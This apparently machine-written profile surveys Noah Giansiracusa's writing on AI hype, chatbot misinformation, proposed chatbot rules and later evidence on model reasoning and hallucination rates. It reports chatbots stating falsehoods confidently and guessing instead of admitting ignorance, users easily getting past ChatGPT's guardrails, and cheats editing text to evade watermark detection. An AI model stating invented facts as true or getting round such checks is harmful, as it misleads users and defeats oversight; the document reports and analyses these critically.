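# Noah Giansiracusa's Commentary on AI Hype and Large Language Models

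## Who Noah Giansiracusa is and what he has written about AI

Noah Giansiracusa is a mathematician at Bentley University, a business school near Boston, who writes about algorithms and artificial intelligence for readers without a technical background. He has published two books and has written for outlets including TIME, Scientific American and The Washington Post. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, several of his articles have covered large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

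"AI hype" means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Giansiracusa had already written a book on fake news when ChatGPT appeared. He came to AI hype through that earlier subject, and it influences what he chooses to criticise.

### Career and books

Giansiracusa earned his doctorate in mathematics at Brown University, according to AI in Academia's *Professor Noah Giansiracusa*, a biography from a podcast he co-hosts. Tech Policy Press' *Noah Giansiracusa* lists his research interests as algebraic geometry (the study of solutions to systems of polynomial equations), machine learning, empirical legal studies, phylogenetics and misinformation. His interest in machine learning is mainly in topological and geometric data analysis, the study of shape in large data sets, which is fairly different from chatbot engineering.

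He is also affiliated with Harvard. *Robin Hood Math*, a 2025 notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, describes him as a visiting scholar. *About Noah*, the biography on his website, describes him as a faculty associate.

In October 2025 he won the 2026 JPBM Communications Award. He was chosen for his books, media work and public engagement on the effects of algorithms on society, according to Amstat News' *Joint Policy Board for Mathematics Communications Award*. Four American mathematics and statistics societies back the prize, which dates from 1988. It goes to people who bring mathematical ideas to non-mathematical audiences on a sustained basis, according to the American Mathematical Society's *JPBM Communications Award*. Past winners include Roger Penrose, Martin Gardner and Nate Silver. The prize recognizes skill in explaining things, so it is little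 evidence either way about whether his judgements of AI are right.

The first book, *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News*, came out in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT. Its subtitle mentions deepfakes, social media and GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor from OpenAI. Much of the book is about money. In *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, a Bentley article on the book, Mastantuono describes how Google's automated system places more than 30 billion ad impressions a day on other companies' sites, which has channelled revenue to publishers of fake news. On YouTube, recommendations drive 70% of viewing time. A viewer who watches one conspiracy video gets more on the same theme from other creators, and comes away feeling that many independent signs point to one hidden truth. The "prevent" in the title refers to uses of algorithms that Giansiracusa favours, such as spotting hate speech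 or pushing verified news up the search rankings.

He told Mastantuono that even the best AI algorithms of the time "don't form abstract conceptualizations or common sense the way a human brain does". He said they find patterns in data and need human guidance. This claim about the limits of AI is broader than any in his later TIME and Scientific American articles on chatbots, and it concerns systems of GPT-3's generation.

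*Robin Hood Math*, published on 5 August 2025, is about the formulas that companies and institutions use to rank things and people. For instance, U.S. News and World Report's college rankings give the most weight to how administrators at other institutions regard a school, which Giansiracusa calls "a popularity contest" (Publishers Weekly, *Robin Hood Math*, 2025). Readers can build a different ranking by choosing their own factors.

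The tool for this is the weighted sum. Science News Explores' *Understanding algorithms* works through an example from the book. Someone choosing a dog ranks three breeds from 1 to 3 on how good they are with children, how well they guard a house and how they suit the owner on exercise. With equal weights the St. Bernard wins with 7 points. If the buyer doubles the weight on children, the golden retriever goes to 9 and the St. Bernard only to 8. Social media feeds rank posts in much the same way, with probabilities as the inputs:

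score of a post = (weight of a share × probability that you share it) + (weight of a comment × probability that you comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The scores do not account for whether a post is accurate or whether the user will be glad to have read it.

### How a large language model produces text

A language model also works by scoring, but it scores words. In Scientific American's *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, Giansiracusa describes two stages of training. First, an algorithm processes a massive amount of text and learns to predict missing words. After seeing enough sentences about cloudy days, it learns that "it might" is likely to be followed by "rain" in that context. It can then write one word at a time, like the autocomplete on a phone. In the second stage, human evaluators score its output on measures such as accuracy and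 relevance, and the developers use those scores to adjust it.

The arithmetic behind this is simple to state. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a collection of numbers that reflects how people use it. From the numbers for the text so far it calculates a probability for every word that could come next. The program picks one, usually among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps, where the upright bar means "given":

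P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, each word in the training text carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the model gave "rain" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if it gave "rain" 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training gradually changes the model's internal numbers, typically billions of them, to reduce the total penalty.

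That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. A model still learns many facts, because it can hardly predict text about chemistry or history well without absorbing a good deal of both subjects. But where the training text is thin or repeats a popular mistake, the likely continuation differs from the true one. False claims about elections are an example of such mistakes. *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, which Giansiracusa wrote with Mekela Panditharatne for the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, points out that the same false stories about voting machines and mail ballots return at every American election. The training text therefore contains many of them.

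Language models can invent references when they have little text on a subject to draw on. A model that has processed an enormous number of footnotes can give a high probability to a plausible surname, then to a plausible year, a title in the right style and a journal that publishes such articles, even though the article does not exist. The Brennan Center piece warned voters about footnotes that look authoritative but link to nothing. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

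The second stage of training discourages these errors, since evaluators can mark an answer down for being wrong. Giansiracusa wrote in TIME that GPT-3 and ChatGPT were believed to be similar in size, and that the biggest change between them was this human feedback, much of which served to filter out offensive and harmful output. But evaluators can only penalise the mistakes they notice, and mistakes in fluent text are easy to miss. Developers have since added training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and many chatbots now search the web before they reply. His 2023 description leaves out these changes, but chatbots still generate text word by word.

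Well-written errors are still difficult to catch. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that the remaining false answers appear among plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

A hallucination differs from misinformation, which is false or misleading information in circulation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The TIME article has examples of both. In November 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Galactica, a model for summarising and writing scientific papers, and withdrew it after three days. One user had easily got it to write a convincing medical paper on the benefits of eating broken glass, a falsehood the user had asked for. At a popular question-and-answer site for programmers, people posted plausible but wrong AI answers faster than the moderators could deal with them,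 and the site banned AI content. Better accuracy would help with the programming site's problem, which was plain error, but it would not stop a model from writing falsehoods on request and might even make them more persuasive.

### Capability, reliability and presentation

Complaints about hype tend to run together three sorts of claim, and different evidence bears on each.

Capability is what a model can do at its best on a kind of task, so one verified success is enough to show it, and repeated failures don't disprove it. Giansiracusa credits language models with a lot of capability. He wrote in Scientific American that computers now "write as fluently as people. Or even better." The Brennan Center piece calls ChatGPT "leaps and bounds" ahead of its predecessors in popularity and capability. His alarm about disinformation depends on this capability, because a model that wrote badly would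 produce poor propaganda.

Reliability is how consistently a model gets a kind of task right across repeated tries and changes of wording. It has to be measured as a rate, because a single success proves almost nothing. If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly nine times out of ten, and the tries are independent, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A user who tests it once will probably be impressed, but a business that runs it ten thousand times a day should expect about a thousand errors. Giansiracusa was making claims about reliability when he wrote in TIME that all the new AI search engines "continue to hallucinate", and when he called OpenAI's experimental tool for detecting ChatGPT's output "terribly unreliable".

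Presentation is how companies and the press describe what a system does or how fast the field is moving. One can test such a description against the record, as Giansiracusa did with a claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that the company's AI filters caught nearly all the hate speech on its platform. Giansiracusa replied that evidence from the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen suggested roughly the opposite.

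The three can vary independently. A company can demonstrate a real capability with one well-chosen example and leave the audience to assume that every answer will be as good. The capability is genuine, but the implied reliability is hype. Similarly, if a new model does something the old one could not, that refutes a sceptic who said it was impossible, but not one who said such models fail too often to be trusted.

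### His articles since ChatGPT

These are the pieces on AI and algorithms since November 2022 that carry his name as author or co-author:

- **February 2023, TIME:** "Big Tech Hasn't Fixed AI's Misinformation Problem—Yet", on how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta take false and harmful output. The month follows from the events it mentions, among them Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard.
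- **17 March 2023, Scientific American:** *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, on rules for disclosing how companies train chatbots and for detecting chatbot text.
- **2023, April or later, Brennan Center:** "How AI Puts Elections at Risk—And the Needed Safeguards", with Panditharatne, on disinformation in the 2024 American campaign. It also ran as Ms. Magazine's *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*.
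- **5 September 2023, probably The Washington Post:** *We can't stop AI, but here's how we might shape its effects*, a review of *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Bentley's notice of the review names no outlet.
- **About late 2023, The Washington Post:** "Lawsuits aren't the best way to keep the tech industry honest", with a co-author, on making companies vet products for safety before release. Bentley University's *In the News* lists it without a date, among items from that autumn.
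- **August 2025, TIME:** *How the Secret Algorithms Behind Social Media Actually Work*, an excerpt from *Robin Hood Math* on how feeds rank posts.

None of the six pieces is mainly about overstated AI ability. Two are mainly about misinformation, two about regulation and one about social media. The sixth, a review, is about how new technologies strengthen each other, going by Bentley's one-line description. The TIME article of February 2023 comes nearest to a critique of hype, with its remarks on hallucinating search engines and on Meta's account of its own filters, but its main question is which company will build something people can trust. None of the pieces makes a sustained argument that language models cannot reason or that progress is about to stall. At least two of the six were co-written, so their views are not Giansiracusa's alone.

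Giansiracusa has also written for Barron's, the Boston Globe, Wired, Slate and Fast Company, according to his AI in Academia biography. His Tech Policy Press profile lists the last four but not TIME or Scientific American, so he probably began writing for those four before ChatGPT. *Noah Giansiracusa*, his profile at a speakers' agency, also lists a Boston Globe article, "Better living through mathematical literacy?", but under a heading for articles "featuring" him, so someone else may well have written it.

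Reporters have quoted him on a wider range of subjects than he has written about. Bentley University's *Media Coverage* lists his comments on the guest list of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI summit, on how machines and people learn differently, and on a poll that found Americans mistrustful of AI. According to Bentley, he predicted early in 2023 that disinformation and scams would rise as AI tools spread. He was more relaxed about AI in the classroom, saying, in Bentley's summary, that people would have to adjust their sense of what is acceptable, much as they had with Wikipedia.

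## What he argues about chatbots, companies and regulation

Most of Giansiracusa's arguments about chatbots date from 2023, when the large technology companies were rushing to respond to ChatGPT. He worried mainly about false and harmful output, which he thought some companies took much more seriously than others. He wanted the law to make all of them disclose more. He has said very little about whether language models can reason, nearly all of it in one interview. No one seems to have published a reply to any of his articles.

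### How he compared the companies

In early 2023 Microsoft had just spent $10 billion on a partnership with OpenAI, Google had declared an internal "code red", and Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be a "leader in generative AI". Much of the discussion was about which company had the biggest model or the most training data. Giansiracusa suggested in TIME that it might also matter a lot which company built a system people could trust.

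His main evidence was two products released within weeks of each other. OpenAI had refined ChatGPT with extensive human feedback, and it set records for adoption. Meta's Galactica had no comparable filters and lasted three days. He concluded that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because OpenAI cared about limiting toxic output. LeCun said of another Meta chatbot, which was released in August 2022 and which few people used, that "it was boring because it was made safe". Giansiracusa thought this was the wrong lesson, because by most accounts its safety features were crude and didn't work well, and ChatGPT had since shown that people want a safe product.

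I think a reader should discount this comparison somewhat.

Giansiracusa himself notes that human feedback made ChatGPT more useful as well as less offensive, and users may have come just for the usefulness. Galactica was also meant for scientists, a much smaller audience. We can't tell which of these explanations is right by comparing only two products.

He also ranked the companies by what their executives said, placing Microsoft best and Meta worst. Microsoft blamed users in 2016 when it had to withdraw Tay, an early chatbot that turned racist, but by February 2023 its president, Brad Smith, was warning that some people would use AI to "undermine democracy" and calling for joint work on guardrails. Giansiracusa called this the right attitude. At Meta, LeCun had dismissed the risk of disinformation and blamed users for Galactica's failure. Giansiracusa was less sure about Google. After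 the 2016 American election, a reporter asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether fake news could have been decisive. Pichai said "Sure", while Zuckerberg called the idea "pretty crazy". Giansiracusa thought the difference small but indicative.

Statements like these are easy for a company to make, and they are weak evidence of how it will build its next product. Giansiracusa was stricter with Meta, checking LeCun's claim about hate speech filters against a whistleblower's evidence. He did remark that Microsoft's work on responsible AI began right after Tay, perhaps not by coincidence.

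In the same article, he writes that the media had treated Microsoft's new Bing search engine "with kid gloves" and ridiculed Google's Bard, although all the new search engines were hallucinating. If both products had the same fault, the difference in coverage was little help to readers deciding which one to trust.

### Why he thought false output would persist

Giansiracusa wrote in TIME that people who wanted harmful text could easily get around ChatGPT's guardrails, and that the search engines produced false statements nobody had asked for. Human feedback had reduced both problems, but he called OpenAI's work "just a start". That September he wrote that the tendency to state falsehoods confidently seemed unlikely to go away "anytime soon", though he did not say the problem was insoluble.

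In his account, the harm depends on the volume of AI-generated content. The programmers' site that banned AI answers was an early case, and the top AI conference banned AI-generated content at about the same time. He also cited the Eurasia Group, a geopolitical consultancy, which ranked generative AI as the third biggest risk of 2023, behind Russia and China.

The elections article that he and Mekela Panditharatne wrote for the Brennan Center applies this to voting. Because the training text is already full of recurring election falsehoods, a model can easily write new versions that look authoritative. Each one costs almost nothing to produce, but people still have to spend time checking and correcting it. A fluent, cheap model can do this without being especially intelligent.

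This argument is about the supply of falsehoods and does not settle how many more people would believe them. Voters have limited attention, and a thousand new versions of a familiar story may mostly reach people who already accept it.

### Three rules for chatbots

In March 2023 nearly everyone in the debate agreed AI needed regulation, but few said what the rules should be. Mira Murati, who led the team behind ChatGPT, had said governments should be involved, but not how. Elon Musk had asked for "some kind of, like, regulatory authority". In Scientific American, Giansiracusa proposed three rules for chatbots alone. Companies were already releasing chatbots, and he thought a wider law would get bogged down in self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the "slim but nonzero chance" of catastrophe that some people feared.

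He began by granting that computers now write as fluently as people, "or even better". His proposals depend on this, because readers could recognise clumsy computer-written text without a hidden mark.

The first rule would make companies publish the text on which they first train any consumer chatbot. He compared this disclosure to the ingredient list on food. A chatbot learns to write like its sources, so one trained on Reddit will sound like a Reddit user. He was concerned about toxic or conspiratorial material in the training text. People could avoid chatbots trained on unseemly sites, and public pressure might persuade companies to leave those sites out.

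Nobody could read all of a chatbot's training text, even if it were published. *AI Lie*, a 2023 Tom's Hardware article by the journalist Avram Piltch, put GPT-3's training text at roughly 375 billion words, which would take a person about 2,378 years to read without stopping. Consumers would probably find a list of the source websites and their shares of the total more useful than the text itself, although researchers could search the full text for particular falsehoods.

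His second rule would require companies to write and publish careful guidelines for the human evaluators who score a chatbot's answers in the later stage of training. One of ChatGPT's engineers had said in general terms that the chatbot should be helpful, truthful and nontoxic, and should refuse certain requests. Giansiracusa suspected that the instructions to the evaluators, some of them low-wage contract workers in Kenya, were more detailed. He worried about hidden political slant and careless training. Musk was reportedly recruiting a team to build a rival to ChatGPT, which he thought too "woke", and without published guidelines the public could not know what that would mean in practice.

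The third rule would require developers to watermark their chatbots' text by slightly changing how often the chatbots use certain words. The change would be too small for readers to notice but large enough for a computer to detect. Developers would register their chatbots and watermarks with a federal agency, and anyone could paste a passage into the agency's website to see which chatbot probably wrote it. The rule is meant to help schools, publishers and websites that ban chatbot text but have no good way to enforce the ban.

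In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a different division after each word, and the program is more likely to pick the next word from one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary writing come from the favoured half, so a 200-word passage would have about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average, and the odds of this happening by chance are below one in ten million.

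The test is much weaker on short answers or reworded text. A public checking site would also help cheats, who could keep editing a passage until the site no longer detected the watermark. The watermark only identifies the writer, so it can't show whether what a chatbot wrote is true.

Giansiracusa wrote that the three rules would not slow AI progress or make chatbots less useful. This is fairly plausible for watermarks and the guidelines, but less so for disclosing the training text. The picture agency Getty Images was already suing the maker of an image generator over the use of its pictures, and within months novelists were suing OpenAI over their books. A published list of training material would have given such plaintiffs evidence, so a company might well have trained on less.

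None of the rules requires a chatbot's answers to be accurate, which is a larger gap. People would learn more about a product that still hallucinates, and he had called hallucination an unsolved problem a month earlier.

Later that year, in the Washington Post article on lawsuits and the tech industry, he and a co-author wanted companies to vet the safety of their products before releasing them, according to Bentley University. This is a stronger measure than disclosure, which leaves consumers to protect themselves, because it puts the work on the company. He seems to have moved towards stricter regulation between March and late 2023, but the article was about the tech industry in general and he shared the byline, so it is only modest evidence of a harder line on chatbots.

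### What he accepts and rejects in *The Coming Wave*

Giansiracusa addresses hype most directly in his September 2023 Washington Post review of Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*. He writes that the tech industry always says the next thing will transform society, and that sometimes it is right. In his view, personal computers, the internet, smartphones and social media justified their hype, but NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership) and the metaverse (Meta's hoped-for virtual world) did not.

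Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, he thought it was too early to say which group chatbots belonged to. He saw three problems: chatbots were expensive to run, they kept stating falsehoods, and Microsoft's use of them in Bing had not weakened Google's dominance of web search. However, he thought AI as a whole was part of a "massive technological wave". He described AI as the third stage of data science, after classical statistics and the big data of the early 2000s. In this stage, systems generate data and act on their own predictions.

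He adds that people will probably label as AI whatever techniques bring about the big changes of the coming decades. That is a shrewd point about language, but it makes his forecast hard to get wrong, because any important new technique would count as AI.

Giansiracusa accepts much of Suleyman's argument. Suleyman holds that AI, genetic engineering and other new technologies speed each other up, and that together they spread power by making it cheaper to act on information, whereas the internet made it cheaper to broadcast information. Giansiracusa finds this framing reasonable. He also agrees that technological waves are nearly unstoppable and that people shouldn't want to stop them, because stagnation is not a solution. That leaves directing them, and he praises Suleyman for concrete suggestions on regulation, international cooperation and tax. The review aggregator Book Marks, on its page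 *Noah Giansiracusa*, classed the piece as a "Rave".

Giansiracusa was glad that the book avoided "Hollywood robot takeovers", and he wrote of "fanciful doomsday prophesying" in tech circles. But he agreed with its argument that deliberate weaponization, or accidents of unprecedented scale, could do a lot of damage.

His criticisms of Suleyman were as follows:

- Suleyman takes exponential progress as a given "when it isn't".
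- He underplays the human cost of building AI systems, a subject Giansiracusa had already raised about contract workers at Meta and in Kenya.
- He describes his own warnings about AI and leaves out many other people who had been giving them for years, including every one of the women in a Rolling Stone article on the subject.
- He suggests that companies should not distribute AI systems widely, although many experts think open distribution is the best way to find faults.

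The first criticism matters most for hype. Progress is exponential if it keeps doubling over equal periods, and past doubling can't establish that this will continue. Something that doubles every year until it nears a ceiling looks the same early on as something that doubles forever. Giansiracusa objected to Suleyman's certainty but did not predict that progress would slow down.

The last criticism fits badly with his own proposal for watermarks. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can usually switch off the watermark, so a government that took watermarking seriously would have a reason to restrict open models.

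### Reasoning and mathematics

His fullest statement on how language models work is in Piltch's article, which is mainly about copyright. Piltch asked whether a machine that trains on other people's writing is doing what a human reader does. Giansiracusa said it was not, citing scale and the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

"I think the AI mostly interpolates," Giansiracusa said, since with so much data it can always find points between the examples in that data. To interpolate is to estimate a value between known values, and to extrapolate is to estimate one beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at 9 a.m. and 11 a.m. can make a good guess for 10 a.m., but a guess for midnight requires some understanding of how days work. Giansiracusa argued that people extrapolate from very little. A baby who drops food on the floor quickly learns about gravity and its parents'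 moods, and someone writing a play doesn't read every play in existence and average them.

This picture is natural for a mathematician but hard to test, because a piece of text varies in thousands of ways at once. Suppose a new text has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each of 1,000 independent features. The chance that it does so on all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. By that strict standard, almost everything a chatbot writes is extrapolation. A looser standard would count any new combination of familiar pieces as interpolation, but that would also cover a lot of human work, including much of mathematics.

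He also hedged the claim with "I think" and "mostly", and used it to argue that the law may treat machines and readers differently. He did not say that a model could never prove a theorem. The harsher claims in the article come from Piltch, who asked GPT-4 to multiply 42,671 by 21,892, got a wrong answer, and concluded from this and some logic puzzles that chatbots lack "actual understanding".

Giansiracusa hosts a podcast with his Bentley colleague Gaurav Shah. In their episode notes, in *AI in Academia*, they describe a September 2025 conversation with the mathematician Nathan Carter, who was studying whether AI can grade students' proofs accurately. Grading a proof is a good test of reasoning, since one false step can ruin an argument in which every sentence reads well. The research was Carter's, and neither host gives a verdict in the notes. Giansiracusa does not seem to have written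 about AI systems that prove new theorems, which is a little surprising for someone who started out in pure mathematics.

### His views since 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Giansiracusa commented for a news story about its mixed reviews. Bentley University gives the story's headline but says only that he offered "perspective", so it is unclear whether he was disappointed with the model.

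His own writing that year was mostly about other kinds of algorithm. *How To Beat the Algorithms That Are Designed To Exploit Us*, which summarizes his book *Robin Hood Math*, covers credit scores, software that rates job applicants, and the $7.5 million that the American disaster agency FEMA assigns to a statistical life. His remedy is for people to learn the formulas and use them for their own ends. This resembles the thinking behind the ingredient lists of 2023, except that readers no longer have to wait for a law. The podcaster Mitch Joel, introducing a conversation with him about the book, summarized his position as the view that algorithms are neither good nor bad in themselves but shift power according to who uses them.

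In a 2026 interview, Higher Education Digest's *Noah Giansiracusa, Visiting Scholar, Harvard University*, his most confident prediction was that companies will work ads into chatbot conversations and use what people confide to chatbots to target ads elsewhere on the web. He called this trend "nearly undeniable and inescapable".

This is a change from September 2023, when he thought chatbots might still turn out to be a passing fad. A forecast about ads in intimate chatbot conversations depends on people continuing to have them, and he also said that AI would "almost surely" have a bigger effect on research than email did. He had come to expect the technology to be more lasting and important, but he did not say in the interview whether the models had become more accurate or better at reasoning.

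He is still wary of AI's effects. He said that Shah is more optimistic about technology than he is, although in February 2026 the two hosts wrote that a guest's account of using AI with business students had left them "a little more optimistic about the future". He was gloomier about research. Email made correspondence and peer review faster, but it also left academics with so many messages that they barely have time for research. He suspects that AI will likewise speed everything up until researchers have even less time to think deeply, and he hopes he is wrong.

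## How his claims compare with opposing views and later models

Giansiracusa does not seem to have said how the models of 2025 and 2026 affect the views he published in 2023. The mathematicians, fact-checkers and bloggers with opposing views wrote about chatbots or about sceptics in general, so their evidence is relevant to his claims only where the subjects overlap.

### Can the models reason?

Giansiracusa claims that language models mostly interpolate between the examples in their training data. On 25 March 2023, he also wrote a Twitter thread about a New York Times essay on the dangers of AI by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Giansiracusa (2023) agreed with much of what they wrote but thought they confused fluency with understanding. He wrote that systems like GPT-4 do not "plan their actions" or know what effect their words have on people.

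The best case against him comes from mathematics, where a proof is a chain of dependent steps and experts can check each one. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for an unofficial gold medal.

Many mathematicians had doubts, which Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University set out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Five models already on the market had failed to produce a single fully correct solution to the same Olympiad problems. Riehl also thought it unfair to compare AI systems with students, because the systems often generate many solutions, grade them and submit the best. Suppose a model solves a problem on one try in five. Over 20 independent tries, the chance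 of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the model can also identify the correct solution, it will almost always submit one.

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal, he was no use to the research mathematicians there. This fitted Riehl's experience with chatbots, whose arguments tended to be correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research, where every model she asked made the same mistake about infinite-dimensional categories.

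A year later, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% on the contest's 2026 problems, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026). *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. A perfect score doesn't show how many attempts a system made on each problem, so Riehl's complaint about method could still apply.

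Buzzard's objection was harder to meet, and an internal OpenAI model had met it in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows barely faster than n itself, and eventually falls below n^1.01, n^1.001 or any other fixed power above 1. To disprove this, someone had to show that for some fixed δ above zero there are arrangements of ever more points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The model did so, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

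According to the blog post *Mathematics is not rational really*, the prominent mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales have since cited the result as one whose legitimate author is an AI. Hales gave this as a reason for not endorsing the Leiden Declaration, which has a passage on human authorship.

If reasoning means working through several dependent steps to an answer, the proof shows that at least one model can reason at research level about a problem that people had failed to solve for 80 years. Someone could still call the proof interpolation, but only in a loose sense that also covers much of human mathematics.

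The proof doesn't show what goes on inside the model. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, a claim that was out of date within about two months. But they also observed that systems with superhuman results on some problems make absurd errors on others, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. In their view, developers often reduce these errors by adding independent testing and verification, without directly improving the model's "understanding". This is close to Giansiracusa's point about fluency, which a correct proof doesn't refute.

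Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. The episode mentions Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from people who knew the answers. This is a good warning about tests with known answers, but it applies less to the Erdős problem because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

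Giansiracusa's remark about planning has held up less well. Developers now run models as agents, which break a long software job into steps, carry them out and change course when one fails. But he was mainly discussing the manipulation of people, and he based his remark on the model's lack of feedback. Google knows which ads he is likely to click, he wrote, while GPT-4 could not predict what a conversation would lead him to do. The ads he now expects in chatbot conversations could supply some of that feedback.

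### Can their answers be trusted?

Giansiracusa's claim in 2023 was that chatbots would probably keep stating falsehoods with confidence for some time.

The best reply is that the alternatives to chatbots are no better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an August 2026 test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine as failing only if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Even by that lenient standard, the search engines failed more often.

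AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, which matters because people see those summaries without choosing to consult an AI. Two days before NPR's story, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published articles on those claims. Foreign propaganda may be an easier test, if fact-checkers have had longer to write about it.

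NewsGuard's regular audits are less favourable than its test with NPR. The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, The Decoder noted, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. By subtraction, the share of replies that corrected the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline suggests.

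The figures also fluctuate a lot. The rate was 20% in July 2025, a month before it reached 35%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, when the company tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. With so few claims, a single one that most of the chatbots get wrong can move the average by several points, so the January figure is weak evidence of improvement since August. The differences between products are probably more informative. In August 2025, the rate was 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 40% for ChatGPT and about 57% for Inflection's chatbot.

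NewsGuard blames much of the rise on web search. In one test, it asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a story that a Russian influence operation had invented. Six repeated it as fact. A network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites had spread the story, and such sites are made largely for AI systems to find. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the chatbots also confused long-established newspapers with Russian imitations, so their citations did not guarantee quality.

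In 2023, Giansiracusa was worried about chatbots making things up and about falsehoods in their training text. A chatbot that finds a false article and summarises it accurately has a different fault, because it has not made anything up. Better language models won't fix this on their own, because the chatbot also has to identify reliable sources.

For plain invention, the better measure is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions, sets aside those they answer correctly, and counts how many of the rest they answered wrongly when they could have declined. It calls this share the hallucination rate. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The other rates here come from its October article *Gemini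 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

Suppose each model gets 60 of 100 questions right. That leaves 40, and a 59% rate means about 24 wrong answers and 16 refusals. The same sum for all four models gives:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 4 | 36 |
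| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 2 | 38 |

The models don't all know the same amount, so a model that guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer can still make fewer errors overall. On a 100-question test, a model that gets 90 right and guesses on 59% of the others makes about 6 errors, while one that gets 30 right and guesses on 11% of the others makes about 8.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered an explanation of why models guess. They trace some errors to the first stage of training. If a fact such as an obscure person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has no pattern to learn it from. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

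Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, discourage this. They usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues would subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing scores better on average only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error loses three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

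Kalai and colleagues complained mainly about scoring, whereas The Bachelor, the student newspaper of Wabash College, put most of the blame on people who prefer confident answers when they rate a chatbot. That preference may well contribute. The researchers also argued that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer, although The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had admitted language models will always hallucinate. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% suggests they were right about this. It also means that the high rates of some other leading models are partly their developers' choice, which supports Giansiracusa's old view that companies differ in how much they care about false output.

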